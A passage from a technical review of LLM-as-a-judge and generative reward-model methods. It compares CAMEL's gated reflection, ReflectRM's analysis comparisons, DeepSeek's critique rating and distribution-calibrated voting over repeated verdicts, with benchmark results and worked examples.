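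The two models also differ in more than the forced verdicts. The other model trained on a prompt that asked for only one verdict, so it never practised reflection. It also received twice as many attempts per pair, to make up for CAMEL's doubled data. The difference of 0.2 points therefore combines the effects of forced verdicts, practice at reflecting and how the attempts were spread. Forced verdicts could still matter if another change offset their benefit. A cleaner test would train CAMEL the same way, but on its own first verdicts instead of forced ones.

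Reinforcement learning on the single verdict raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 72.7% to 83.5% without any reflection, which is better than gated CAMEL's 81.9%. Adding reflection to that model raised accuracy by only 0.5 points on RM-Bench and lowered it by 1.2 on RewardBench, but raised it by 11.3 on JudgeBench. The model would therefore benefit from a gate that could pick out problems like those in JudgeBench. Zhu and colleagues' ablation applies reflection to every pair, so it doesn't show whether a gate based on the margin could do this.

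### Revising or just reasoning

CAMEL gives its first verdict without analysis and its second after an analysis. A better second verdict may therefore show only that judges do better when they reason, not that they benefit from reviewing an earlier answer.

The length of the reflections suggests this. The reflections that Zhu and colleagues describe as brief are about as long as another judge's entire analysis. Dividing the average token count by the share of pairs sent to reflection gives about 900 tokens per reflection on RewardBench and 1,200 on RM-Bench. RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B, a judge that reasons first and gives one verdict at the end, averages about 900 and 1,100.

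One of the paper's examples is a chemistry question about how much iron hydroxide dissolves in water. Both responses reach the same equation and differ only in the fourth root they take at the end. CAMEL first picked the wrong response with a margin of 7.5, a probability of more than 99.9%. When forced to reflect, it calculated the root for the first time and changed its verdict.

Judges that never see an earlier verdict also improve when they reason. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning versions of small Qwen3 models were about 10 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench tasks than non-reasoning versions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured consistency and found that asking for the verdict alone generally made judges less stable. On its harder set, Qwen3-30B became much less stable, but a few of the strongest models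 stayed as stable or became slightly more so.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the method most comparable to CAMEL in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*. Their judge also starts with a one-token verdict and reasons only when its confidence is low. But before it reasons, the program puts the word "tie" where the verdict would go, so the judge has no choice of A or B to defend or reverse. They tested it on the same three benchmarks.

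| Judge | First verdict only | Reasoning always | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, 14 billion parameters | 76.8% | 82.9% | +6.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 77.6% | 84.2% | +6.6 |

Reasoning without an earlier verdict improved results at least as much as reflection did in CAMEL. The models differ in size, training data and prompts, so the half-point difference alone doesn't show that either method is better. "Tie" may also hint that the pair is close. Still, revising an earlier verdict seems to explain little of CAMEL's gain.

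Wu and colleagues' counts also show that a correction rate isn't proof of revision. On RM-Bench, their reasoning mode was right on 952 of the 1,575 pairs that the quick verdict got wrong, and wrong on 331 of the 6,387 that it got right. That is a correction rate of 60% and a corruption rate of 5.2%, although the reasoning mode never saw the quick verdict. Any two sets of verdicts on the same pairs yield such rates. (For the other two benchmarks, their tables give conflicting counts of the errors that reasoning repaired.)

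Their gate lost less accuracy than CAMEL's. It uses the gap between the two verdict probabilities and the total probability assigned to other tokens. With this gate, the judge averaged 84.3%, slightly above its score when it always reasoned, and wrote 22.5% fewer tokens. The gate accepted the quick verdict less often than CAMEL's did, on only 39% of pairs.

Reasoning at judging time isn't the only way to reach this level. Wu and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model, which outputs only a score, at 83.2% on the same benchmarks. Its developers trained it on about 20 million preference annotations. The benefit of choosing when to reason may also be smaller for larger judges. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares Qwen3 models of three sizes with and without reasoning, and calculates how much accuracy a perfect choice between the two modes would add. The potential gain shrank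 as the models grew, because without reasoning, the larger models judged better than the smaller ones.

The best evidence that a second look helps comes from a judge with a more informative first pass. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that works in two turns. It first chooses a few criteria that matter for the pair, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible faults in each response. In the second turn, it re-reads the responses with those faults in mind and gives its verdict. Accuracy fell when Jiao and colleagues merged the two turns into one, and also fell, by up to 2.8 points, when they kept both turns but replaced the list of suspected faults with a general instruction to re-evaluate. Three or four turns did worse than two.

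A second pass therefore seems to help when the first has left something specific to check. CAMEL's first pass leaves only a single letter, which can even do harm because judges tend to follow a verdict they find in the prompt. *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a 2026 study of this tendency, gave judges labels and measured how far their verdicts moved towards them. With the study's basic prompt and correct labels, all the movement in every model was towards the label. Forced-verdict training may thus mostly remove a handicap that CAMEL's own prompt creates.

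Some evidence suggests that judges need training to reverse their first verdict. Villuri and colleagues' judges, which had no such training, reversed theirs after reasoning on at most 5.5% of pairs. CAMEL must have reversed at least 10% of its RM-Bench verdicts to achieve its net gain. The CAMEL version trained without forced verdicts must also have reversed many, since it gained 11.3 points from reflection on JudgeBench. Forcing the first verdict therefore doesn't seem to be the only way to teach a judge to reverse it.

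### A test that would separate them

The missing control is a judge that reasons once, with no earlier verdict in its prompt. It would start from the same supervised model as CAMEL and train on the same pairs, with the same reward and number of attempts. Only its prompt would differ, asking for an analysis and then a verdict. Its analyses would need to average as many tokens as CAMEL's reflections, because otherwise a difference in accuracy could come from extra computation.

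If this judge matched CAMEL's 82.9%, reasoning alone would account for the gain. A lower score would mean that examining a first verdict helps, and a higher score would mean that it lowers accuracy. The comparison would need several training runs, because the differences in score may be smaller than the variation between runs.

If reasoning alone accounts for the gain, the gate is still useful because it lets the judge skip reasoning on easy pairs. The developer could use the first verdict only to calculate the margin, and delete it before the judge starts its analysis. That would remove the risk of anchoring and make the forced verdicts unnecessary.

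Another test would take less compute because it needs no new training. A researcher could run the finished CAMEL model twice on each of a set of unseen pairs, once with a forced first verdict of A and once with B. If the final verdict is almost always the same in both runs, the model is reassessing the pair regardless of the first letter. If the final verdict often follows the letter, the forced-verdict training has failed to make it independent of the first verdict.

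## ReflectRM: a judge that compares its own analyses

CAMEL's training rewards a reflection only for its final verdict, as is usual for judges that reason before they decide. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a judge a reward of 1 for naming the better response and 0 otherwise, and also rewards it for being right in both orders of the two responses. *RM-R1* (2025) first trains a judge on reasoning from other models and then rewards only correct verdicts. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for bad formatting and a term for how strongly the judge prefers its choice. None of these rewards depends on whether the analysis is sound.

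The reward still shapes the analysis because, as in CAMEL's training, every token of an output with an above-average reward becomes more likely, including those in the analysis. Suppose one analysis prefers the six-minute egg recipe because eleven minutes would set the yolk, and another prefers it because it is shorter. Both reach the right verdict, so training reinforces both equally.

In one version of Think-J, when the judge gets a pair wrong, a second model receives the correct verdict and writes an analysis leading to it. The judge then learns to imitate that analysis.

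### Right verdicts with poor reasons

Rewarding only the final answer works better in mathematics than in judging, because a faulty derivation rarely arrives at the right number, while a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' analyses with the reasons that human annotators had written. Among verdicts that matched the human choice, the analysis was flawed in 44% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed analyses. The method probably overstates the problem somewhat, because an analysis that finds a real fault the annotator didn't mention also counts as flawed.

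Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the reasons people gave also appear in a judge's analysis. In one of their examples, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Response A exceeds the limit and never names the product. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly preferred response B. o3 found both faults in A, while o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which promised fewer than 100 characters.

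After Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their own judge on verdicts alone, it recovered 21% of the human reasons, down from 25%. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it.

An analysis can also contain the right evidence without affecting the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* tested four judges on fact-checking, where they could call a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or short of evidence. Each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then received its own list and gave a verdict. On claims the dataset labels as conflicting, Claude Sonnet 5 took a side 33 times, and had listed evidence for the other side in 23 of those cases. The same happened in 18 of 27 cases for GPT-5.6 Terra, and in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 for two open models. The judges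 had typically listed two opposing items in these cases.

Some of those verdicts may be reasonable, since a judge can list a piece of evidence and find it weak. The labels are also uncertain, since two people who independently reviewed 20 of the claims never both considered the same one conflicting. Still, these results make it risky to assume that a judge's verdict follows from its analysis. *Faithful or Fabricated?* reached a similar conclusion about judges of summaries, whose explanations often shifted to justify a label planted in the prompt, but it reports no confidence intervals.

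### Training on pairs of analyses

In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to compare two analyses the same way it compares two responses. They started from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and used HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences covering general chat, science, code and several languages.

The untrained model first judges each pair of responses eight times at temperature 1.0. A program discards the pairs that the model gets right every time, because the model would learn little from them. When the eight verdicts disagree, the program takes one analysis that led to the right verdict and one that led to the wrong verdict, and puts them in random order. It labels the one with the right verdict as better without anyone reading the analyses, so the method needs no human labels beyond the original preferences.

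The model then trains on a mixture of about 13,700 ordinary comparisons and 3,400 comparisons of analyses. In a comparison of analyses, the model is given the user's request, both responses and both analyses. It writes its reasons and chooses the analysis it judges more insightful, accurate and fair. This four-to-one ratio gave the best results, and raising the share of analysis comparisons to a third lowered accuracy slightly.

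Qin and colleagues say that learning to prefer one analysis over another reduces the risk of rewarding after-the-fact justification. But the model can do this without weighing the reasoning, because each training pair has one analysis favouring each response. The model could judge the responses again and pick the analysis that agrees with its own verdict.

One experiment in ReflectRM is consistent with this shortcut. A model trained only on pairs of analyses was worse at choosing between analyses than one also trained on ordinary comparisons of responses. ReflectRM concludes that both tasks draw on the same underlying ability to judge. That may be true, but practice at judging responses would also help a model that uses the shortcut. The training data contain no pairs of analyses that reach the same verdict for different reasons. Such pairs would be a better test, because knowing which response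 is better wouldn't help the model choose between them.

### Eight runs and an anchor

To judge a new pair, the trained model again writes eight analyses with verdicts. The program picks one as the anchor, against which the model will compare the other seven. For each output, the program averages the log-probabilities of the 10% of tokens that the model considered least likely. It picks the output with the highest average, which favors outputs with few very unlikely tokens.

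The model then compares each of the other seven analyses with the anchor once, in random order. Those it prefers to the anchor form a group of winners, and the final verdict is the majority vote within that group. The anchor's verdict counts only if the group is empty or tied.

Here is an invented set of eight for the egg recipes, where A is the correct six-minute recipe and B is the longer eleven-minute one.

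| Run | Verdict | Main reason | Average log-probability | Preferred to the anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Eleven minutes sets the yolk | −2.4 | Yes |
| 2 | B | More detail | −2.2 | No |
| 3 | B | Clearer layout | −2.6 | No |
| 4 | B | More thorough | −1.9 | Anchor |
| 5 | A | Shorter | −2.5 | No |
| 6 | B | Explains each step | −2.3 | Yes |
| 7 | A | Six minutes keeps the yolk runny | −2.1 | Yes |
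| 8 | B | Friendlier tone | −2.8 | No |

A plain vote would choose B by five to three. Run 4 becomes the anchor because its average, −1.9, is the highest. Only runs 1, 6 and 7 beat it, and they favour A by two to one, so the final verdict is A, which is correct. The result is fragile, because if run 1 had lost its comparison, runs 6 and 7 would have split the vote, the anchor would have joined it, and B would have won.

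If all eight runs give the same verdict, the seven comparisons can't change it, so a program could skip them. For the same reason, the method can't correct an error that the judge makes in every run.

### How much comes from training

Qin and colleagues report average accuracy over four benchmarks: RewardBench, RM-Bench, the human votes in PPE, and RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday task. They also measured how often the judge was right both before and after the responses were swapped, and they added JudgeBench for this test. The table gives both measures in percent.

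| Version | 4B, accuracy | 8B, accuracy | 4B, right in both orders | 8B, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.7 | 75.1 | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 76.1 | 59.7 | 61.0 |
| Training with analysis pairs | 75.2 | 76.6 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, with self-checking | 76.4 | 77.3 | 64.5 | 63.7 |

The whole method raises the 4B model's accuracy by 3.7 points. Ordinary training adds 0.8, the analysis pairs add 1.7 and self-checking adds 1.2. On the 8B model, the same three steps add 1.0, 0.5 and 0.7 points. Self-checking therefore provides about a third of the total gain at both sizes, and the rest is available from a single run.

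Some of the benefit of the analysis pairs comes from having more data. The 4B model averaged 77.6% on RewardBench and RMB without the extra data, 79.1% when Qin and colleagues added 3,400 ordinary comparisons, and 80.3% when they added the same number of analysis pairs instead. More than half of the improvement on these two benchmarks would therefore have come from extra training data of either kind.

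Adding the analysis pairs raised the 8B model's accuracy on RM-Bench from 77.4% to 81.2% but lowered it on RMB from 76.0% to 73.0%. According to the main results, ordinary training averaged 81.2% on RewardBench and RMB together, so adding the pairs lowered that average to 80.5%. A later table in the paper appears to show a rise from 79.5% to 80.5%, but the scores it gives for ordinary training match those of the untrained model in the main results.

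The paper's most striking result is a 10.2-point gain in what Qin and colleagues call positional consistency. The gain is measured against the untrained 4B model, although the abstract describes it as an improvement over "leading GRMs" (generative reward models). Ordinary training alone accounts for 5.4 of the 10.2 points, and the 8B model gains only 3.9 in total. The measure differs from consistency in the usual sense because a judge gets no credit for picking the same wrong response in both orders. Still, this score rose much more than ordinary accuracy did, which shows that the method makes the 4B judge less dependent on the order of the responses.

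### Against a plain vote

ReflectRM writes 15 outputs for each pair of responses, eight judgements and seven comparisons of analyses. A plain vote over the eight judgements would take about half the computation. The comparisons also have longer prompts, because each includes two analyses as well as the two responses.

Qin and colleagues compared their method with a vote that used matched compute. A judge voting over 15 runs averaged 73.6% on the four benchmarks, against 76.4% for ReflectRM. But the voting judge seems to have had only ordinary training, since its scores are almost identical to the single-run scores of the model trained that way. The model trained on analysis pairs reaches 75.2% in a single run, so training explains 1.6 of the 2.8 points before any self-checking. The paper does not report a 15-run vote by that model.

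The ReflectRM paper doesn't report a plain vote over eight runs by that model either. The closest substitute is a test in which the program replaced the winners with a random group of the same size. The next table shows average scores on RewardBench and RMB for this test and other ways of using the 4B model.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most confident of eight runs | 77.8% |
| One judgement, then review and revision | 78.0% |
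| Single run, always taking the most likely token | 80.3% |
| Vote among randomly chosen runs | 80.9% |
| Self-checking with a random anchor | 81.4% |
| Full ReflectRM | 81.9% |

Self-checking beats a vote by a random subset of the runs by one point. A vote by all eight runs would probably do a little better than the subset, so ReflectRM's advantage over a plain eight-run vote is probably less than a point on these benchmarks. Qin and colleagues give no error ranges, and a difference this small could change with another training run. Whitehouse and colleagues found gains of a similar size from plain voting, with 32 runs raising J1's accuracy on PPE by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

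Two other results matter for designing simpler methods. Choosing the most confident of the eight outputs was less accurate than using an ordinary single run, so fluent wording is a poor guide to whether a verdict is right. Asking the judge to review and revise its own judgement also did worse than keeping the original, assuming that test used the same trained model. Comparing analyses side by side seems safer than asking for a revision, perhaps because it gives the judge an alternative to weigh rather than just a prompt to change its verdict.

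### DeepSeek's separate rating model

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, rather than the judge itself, to rate the judge's analyses. The judge, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters. It writes its own criteria for each request, criticises the responses, and scores each one from 1 to 10. A program pools several runs by adding up the scores.

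The second model, also with 27 billion parameters, reads each critique and rates it with a single number. The program then adds up the scores from only the highest-rated half of the runs. With eight runs, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 70.6% for plain pooling to 72.0%, which is higher than the 71.0% that plain pooling reached with 32 runs. With 32 runs, using the ratings raised accuracy to 72.8%.

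This is better evidence for filtering analyses than Qin and colleagues provide, because only the filter changes while the judge and the number of runs stay the same. The benchmarks and base models differ from ReflectRM's, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. The rating model takes little compute to run because it writes no text, whereas ReflectRM writes seven further analyses. But a developer has to train a second large model and keep it in memory. Liu and colleagues also trained it on critiques from the judge it would rate, so a new version of the judge may need a new rating model. ReflectRM avoids these problems by using one model both to judge and to check, but that model may miss the same errors when it checks its own judgements.

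Despite these differences, both methods learn what a good analysis looks like from whether it picks the right response. Liu and colleagues mark a critique as correct if its scores put the best response first, so their rating model could also succeed by working out which response is better and checking whether the critique agrees.

### Is a right verdict evidence of a sound analysis?

A right verdict is evidence that the judge understood the pair, but it is weaker evidence when the pair is hard. Suppose that in each run a judge either understands the pair and is right, or guesses and is right half the time. Every wrong verdict is then a guess, and on average there are as many right guesses as wrong ones. If seven of eight verdicts are right, about one of the seven was a guess. If five of eight are right, about three of the five were guesses. ReflectRM takes its training pairs only from comparisons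 with mixed verdicts, where guesses make up a larger share of the right verdicts than in comparisons the judge gets right every time.

The resulting labels are noisy, but the program probably won't often label a flawed analysis as better than a sound one, because Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed analyses. More often, it will pair two flawed analyses and label the one that happened to reach the right verdict as better. Such pairs teach the model little about reasoning, although it can still learn from them which response people preferred.

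Disputed preferences cause a different problem, as the worked example in Qin and colleagues' paper shows. A user asks an assistant to keep its replies short. One response simply agrees, while the other agrees and asks how it can help. The anchor favours the first because the extra question isn't necessary. The benchmark's human label favours the second, and so does ReflectRM, after it selects an analysis that praises that response's "proactive engagement". Qin and colleagues present this as correcting an oversight. But the anchor's argument follows from what the user asked for, and a reader could reasonably agree with it. The label shows that somebody preferred the second response, which doesn't establish that the anchor's reasoning was bad.

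Asking a model directly whether an analysis is sound doesn't reliably solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried it on 49 analyses they had checked themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 73% of them, GPT-5 mini about 49% and GPT-4o mini about 27%. When the same models instead compared the main points of each analysis with reasons a person had written, their accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is very small, and the models are old.

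Training can also reward a judge for giving the same reasons as humans. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons match the human ones, so a right verdict with irrelevant reasons gets no reward. This raised the share of human reasons recovered from 21% under verdict-only training to 37%. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 82.9% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, up from 76.8% with verdict-only rewards. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own analysis.

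A chat model trained with the improved judge also did better. Wang, Liu and colleagues used two versions of a 30-billion-parameter judge as reward models for a chat model, and tested the results on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests. On creative writing, the chat model scored 69% with the judge trained on verdicts and reasons, compared with 62% with the judge trained on verdicts alone. Training a judge this way requires people to write down their reasons, which most preference datasets don't include.

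## Distribution-calibrated voting: combining a judge's repeated verdicts

ReflectRM ends with a majority vote among selected analyses, and most methods that run a judge several times end with a similar count. This count records only which response won, so a 5–4 split produces the same label as a 9–0 vote, although the 9–0 vote is much stronger evidence. If each run were independently right 60% of the time, the favoured response would have a 60% chance of being the better one after a 5–4 split and a 97% chance after a 9–0 vote.

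The loss is worse when the judge may also answer "tie". Suppose the judge prefers A in four runs, calls a tie in five and never prefers B. The most frequent verdict is a tie, even though every other verdict favoured A. If the judge instead prefers A in five runs and B in four, the most frequent verdict is A, even though the evidence for A is weaker than in the first case.

*Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues at Google, 2025) replaces the majority vote with a small statistical model that uses all three counts. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

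### Whether to let the judge call a tie

Forbidding ties could avoid the problem, but the judge may then choose between equal responses by position. Dadkhahi and colleagues tested this on 336 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations that human raters had scored as ties, showing each pair in both orders. When forced to choose, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times, a gap of 14.5 percentage points. When the prompt allowed ties, it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and declared a tie 253 times.

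The paper reports a remaining lean of 3.1%, dividing the difference of 21 by all 672 verdicts. Its stated formula divides by only the 419 verdicts that named a winner, which gives 5.0%. The drop is large either way. Qwen3-Next-80B went from an 8.0% lean towards the second position to almost none, and the other two models tested had little bias to begin with.

A small net preference for one position can hide many reversals, because a judge may favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, counted reversals pair by pair. Four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian* in both orders, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. In seven of these eight settings, adding an "Equal" option reduced the share of pairs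 on which the judge chose the same position in both orders. But the share with any disagreement between the two orders rose in six settings, mostly because judges now named a winner in one order and a tie in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, this share rose from 27.1% to 39.2%.

DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever answered "Equal", yet offering that option raised its disagreement from 53.2% to 69.8% when the article came first, so mentioning "Equal" in the prompt changed its other choices. Disagreement fell in all eight settings when the judges assessed each criterion separately, wrote an analysis first and could answer "Equal". They then called more than half of the comparisons equal in both orders. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so it is unknown how many of those summaries were equally good. According to *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a tie is the right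 answer when two responses have the same content, but it loses information when one of them is moderately better.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often a judge calls a tie. On the 336 translation pairs, all of which people had called ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a tie in 12.4% of verdicts with one prompt, 21.3% with a second and 37.6% with a third. DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed between 28.9% and 32.6%. Even with the third prompt, Gemini missed the tie in more than three-fifths of its verdicts. A majority vote over repeated verdicts keeps whatever bias the prompt introduces.

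### Reading the vote count

Dadkhahi and colleagues start by reducing the votes to two numbers. Let a be the number of runs that prefer A, b the number that prefer B, k the number of ties and n the total:

margin feature s = ½ · ln[(a + 1) / (b + 1)]

tie feature t = ln[(k + 1) / (n + 1)]

The margin feature is zero when A and B have the same number of votes and grows as A's lead increases. The tie feature is always zero or negative, and it rises towards zero as more runs result in a tie verdict. Adding 1 to each count keeps the logarithms finite when an option gets no votes.

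Three fitted parameters turn these features into a score for the margin and a score for a tie:

u = β · s

η = η₀ + γ · t

The probabilities of the three outcomes are then

P(A better) = e^u / Z, P(B better) = e^(−u) / Z, P(tie) = e^η / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators. This adapts a 1970 model of paired comparisons by the statistician Roger Davidson. Without the tie term, it has the same form as the equation that turns a reward model's score gap into a probability. The parameter β controls how much a lead counts, η₀ sets how common ties are in general, and γ controls how far the judge's own tie votes raise that figure.

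To fit the parameters, a developer collects the judge's votes on a small set of labelled comparisons, then minimises the squared error in the probability for A plus the squared error in the probability for B, averaged over the comparisons. The Brier reward uses the same squared error.

The last step chooses the verdict with the lowest expected error. Dadkhahi and colleagues place the outcomes on a line, with B at −1, a tie at 0 and A at +1, and measure error as the distance from the correct label. Naming the wrong winner is therefore an error of 2, and confusing a winner with a tie is an error of 1. The expected error is 2 · P(B) + P(tie) for the verdict A, and P(A) + P(B) for a tie. The verdict is therefore A or B if that outcome has a probability above one half, and a tie otherwise.

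### Twelve votes worked through

Suppose a judge compares two translations 12 times, with 6 votes for A, 5 for B and 1 tie. The margin feature is ½ · ln(7/6) = 0.077, and the tie feature is ln(2/13) = −1.87. With β = 0.87, η₀ = −0.755 and γ = 0.56, which are based on the average values that Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted for Chinese-to-English translation, u is 0.067 and η is −1.80. The probabilities are then 49% for A, 8% for a tie and 43% for B.

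The expected error is 0.938 for the verdict A and 0.924 for a tie, so the program returns a tie, where a majority vote would have returned A. The tie is a hedge, because the model assigns a real tie a probability of only 8%. A is still the better choice if the only goal is to maximize the share of exactly correct labels.

With 11 votes for A, none for a tie and 1 for B, the features are 0.896 and −2.56. The probability that A is better rises to 79%, and the program outputs A. The table adds a third set of votes, for which the fitted rule and the majority differ in the other direction.

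| Votes for A, tie, B | P(A) | P(tie) | P(B) | Majority vote | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 5 | 49% | 8% | 43% | A | Tie |
| 11, 0, 1 | 79% | 4% | 17% | A | A |
| 5, 6, 1 | 63% | 13% | 24% | Tie | A |

The boundary depends heavily on the task. With the average parameters for mathematics questions (β = 2.07, η₀ = 6.48, γ = 1.63), A gets only 39% after an 11–1 vote, so the program calls a tie. Only a 12–0 vote produces a winner. These parameters varied widely from one fit to the next, so the exact boundary is uncertain, but they show how strict the fitted rule can be.

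### Errors at four and twelve votes

The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash on two translation tasks and six tasks from RewardBench 2. For the translation tasks, the label was the majority of six human ratings. The program fitted the parameters on 5% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, over 100 random splits. The judge cast half its votes with the responses in one order and half with the order reversed. The table gives the average error on the scale from 0 to 2. The first column, calculated from the label counts, is the error of a program that ignores the judge and calls every pair a tie.

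| Task | Always "tie" | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Fitted, 4 votes | Fitted, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.763 | 0.671 | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.588 |
| Chinese to English | 0.817 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| Factuality | 0.467 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| Focus | 0.505 | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.332 | 0.287 |
| Mathematics | 0.502 | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.306 | 0.285 |
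| Precise instructions | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.451 | 0.414 |
| Safety | 0.502 | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.285 |
| Ties | 0.284 | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.094 | 0.081 |

The fitted rule had the lower error on every task and improved with more votes. Majority voting got worse with more votes on all six RewardBench 2 tasks. On factuality, its error rate rose from 0.615 to 0.647, while the fitted rule's fell from 0.487 to 0.451. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, showed the same pattern.

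The factuality result is less impressive than it looks because the fitted rule mainly learned to call more ties. About 53% of the labels on this task are ties, but the majority vote called a tie on only about 6% of pairs. Calling every pair a tie gives an error of 0.467, which is lower than the fitted rule's error with four votes and only slightly higher than its error with twelve.

On pairs labelled with a winner, the majority vote picked that winner 81% of the time and the fitted rule only 34%. But the fitted rule recognised 75% of the ties, compared with 8% for the majority vote, and it picked the wrong winner on about 14 pairs instead of 66. On Chinese-to-English translation, the fitted rule instead reduced the number of ties. The majority vote called 49% of pairs ties when only 18% were, and the fitted rule cut that to 33%.

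The tie labels in RewardBench 2 are also debatable. Dadkhahi and colleagues labelled a pair a tie if both responses were acceptable or both were not. Outside the Ties task, each question has one right response and three wrong ones, so every "tie" there is a pair of wrong responses. One wrong response can be much better than another, so a judge that prefers a recipe with one small mistake to one with five is arguably correct, but this scoring counts its preference as an error. The translation tasks use human ratings instead, and the fitted rule's advantage over majority voting at twelve votes is smaller there, at 0.060 and 0.030.

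### Letting the model combine its own samples

A judge could also read its earlier outputs and choose the final answer itself. Dadkhahi and colleagues tried universal self-consistency, in which the model picks the most consistent of its samples, and generative self-aggregation, in which it writes a new answer after reading them all.

Neither universal self-consistency nor generative self-aggregation matched the fitted rule on any task. With 12 samples, universal self-consistency beat a plain majority vote on three of the eight tasks, and generative self-aggregation did so on two. On Chinese-to-English translation, universal self-consistency came close to the fitted rule, with an error of 0.505 against 0.497. On English-to-German translation, its error was 0.765, slightly worse than calling everything a tie. Weighting each vote by the probability of the text that produced it didn't help reliably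 either.

The fitted rule has an advantage in these comparisons because only it is tuned on labels. One baseline put the labelled examples in the judge's prompt, but its error was clearly higher on the task of following precise instructions. Dadkhahi and colleagues did not test a majority vote with a fitted cut-off, such as "call a tie unless one side leads by four", which would use the same labels and need only one parameter. Comparing it with the full method would show how much of the gain comes from the statistical model and how much from knowing roughly how many ties to expect.

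### Against individual human raters

For Chinese-to-English translation, Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the judge with each of eight human raters. They removed each rater in turn, took the majority view of the others as the correct label, and measured how often the removed rater and the judge matched it. The judge beat four of the eight raters with two votes per pair, five with four votes, six with eight, and seven with twelve.

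The judge narrowly beat the two most accurate raters, by 57.3% to 56.7% and by 60.9% to 60.6%. Its widest lead was 62.4% to 50.3%. With three possible labels, accuracies of 50% to 62% also show how much these raters disagreed about what counts as a tie.

The judge had an advantage because the program had fitted its tie rate to the crowd's labels, while nobody corrected raters who called ties more or less often than their colleagues. The judge also read each pair twelve times. The result supports using a calibrated judge in place of one more rater on this task, but it doesn't show that the judge understands translation better than the raters it outperformed.

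### Averaging scores instead of counting verdicts

Running a judge repeatedly is one way to measure how its verdicts vary. When a judge scores responses on a numerical scale, the probabilities of the possible scores in a single run also provide some of this information. For example, a judge might give the six-minute egg recipe a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the eleven-minute one a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4. The recipes tie if we compare their most likely scores, which are both 7, but the six-minute recipe wins if we compare their average scores, which are 7.4 and 5.8.

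Wang and colleagues compared a judge's average answer with its most likely one, and the average did better in 92 of 120 combinations of model, task and prompt. Much of the gain came from comparisons where the most likely scores tied even though one response was better. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench comparisons, and the averages picked the right response in 69% of those. A scale from 1 to 99 still left ties on 24% of comparisons, because the model's most likely scores tend to fall on the same few numbers.

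When a judge reasons before scoring, its score distribution loses some of this information. For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, switching from the most likely score to the average raised accuracy from 69.6% to 72.7% with reasoning, and from 72.2% to 79.3% without it. When the average was used, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 cases where they scored responses. The models date from 2024 or earlier and their reasoning was brief, so this may not hold for models trained to reason at length. Because reasoning makes the final token nearly certain, Dadkhahi and colleagues count the verdicts from repeated runs instead of using that token's probability.

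When a judge's output probabilities are unavailable, its scores can still be averaged over several runs. Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each question from 1 to 10. Averaging eight scores per response instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% without any labels. GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% with eight runs, at 1.2 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 run.

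Breaking ties could account for the whole gain. Lail counted an answer as wrong if the right response only tied for the top score, and averaging repeated runs cut such ties from 353 to 77 of about 1,750 questions. This removed 276 automatic errors, more than the net gain of about 170 right answers. Splitting ties still helps a developer who needs a winner, but on the factuality task the fitted rule improved results by declaring ties. The better choice depends on whether equal responses are common and whether the user needs to know about them.

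### Unanimous panels at MagicSchool

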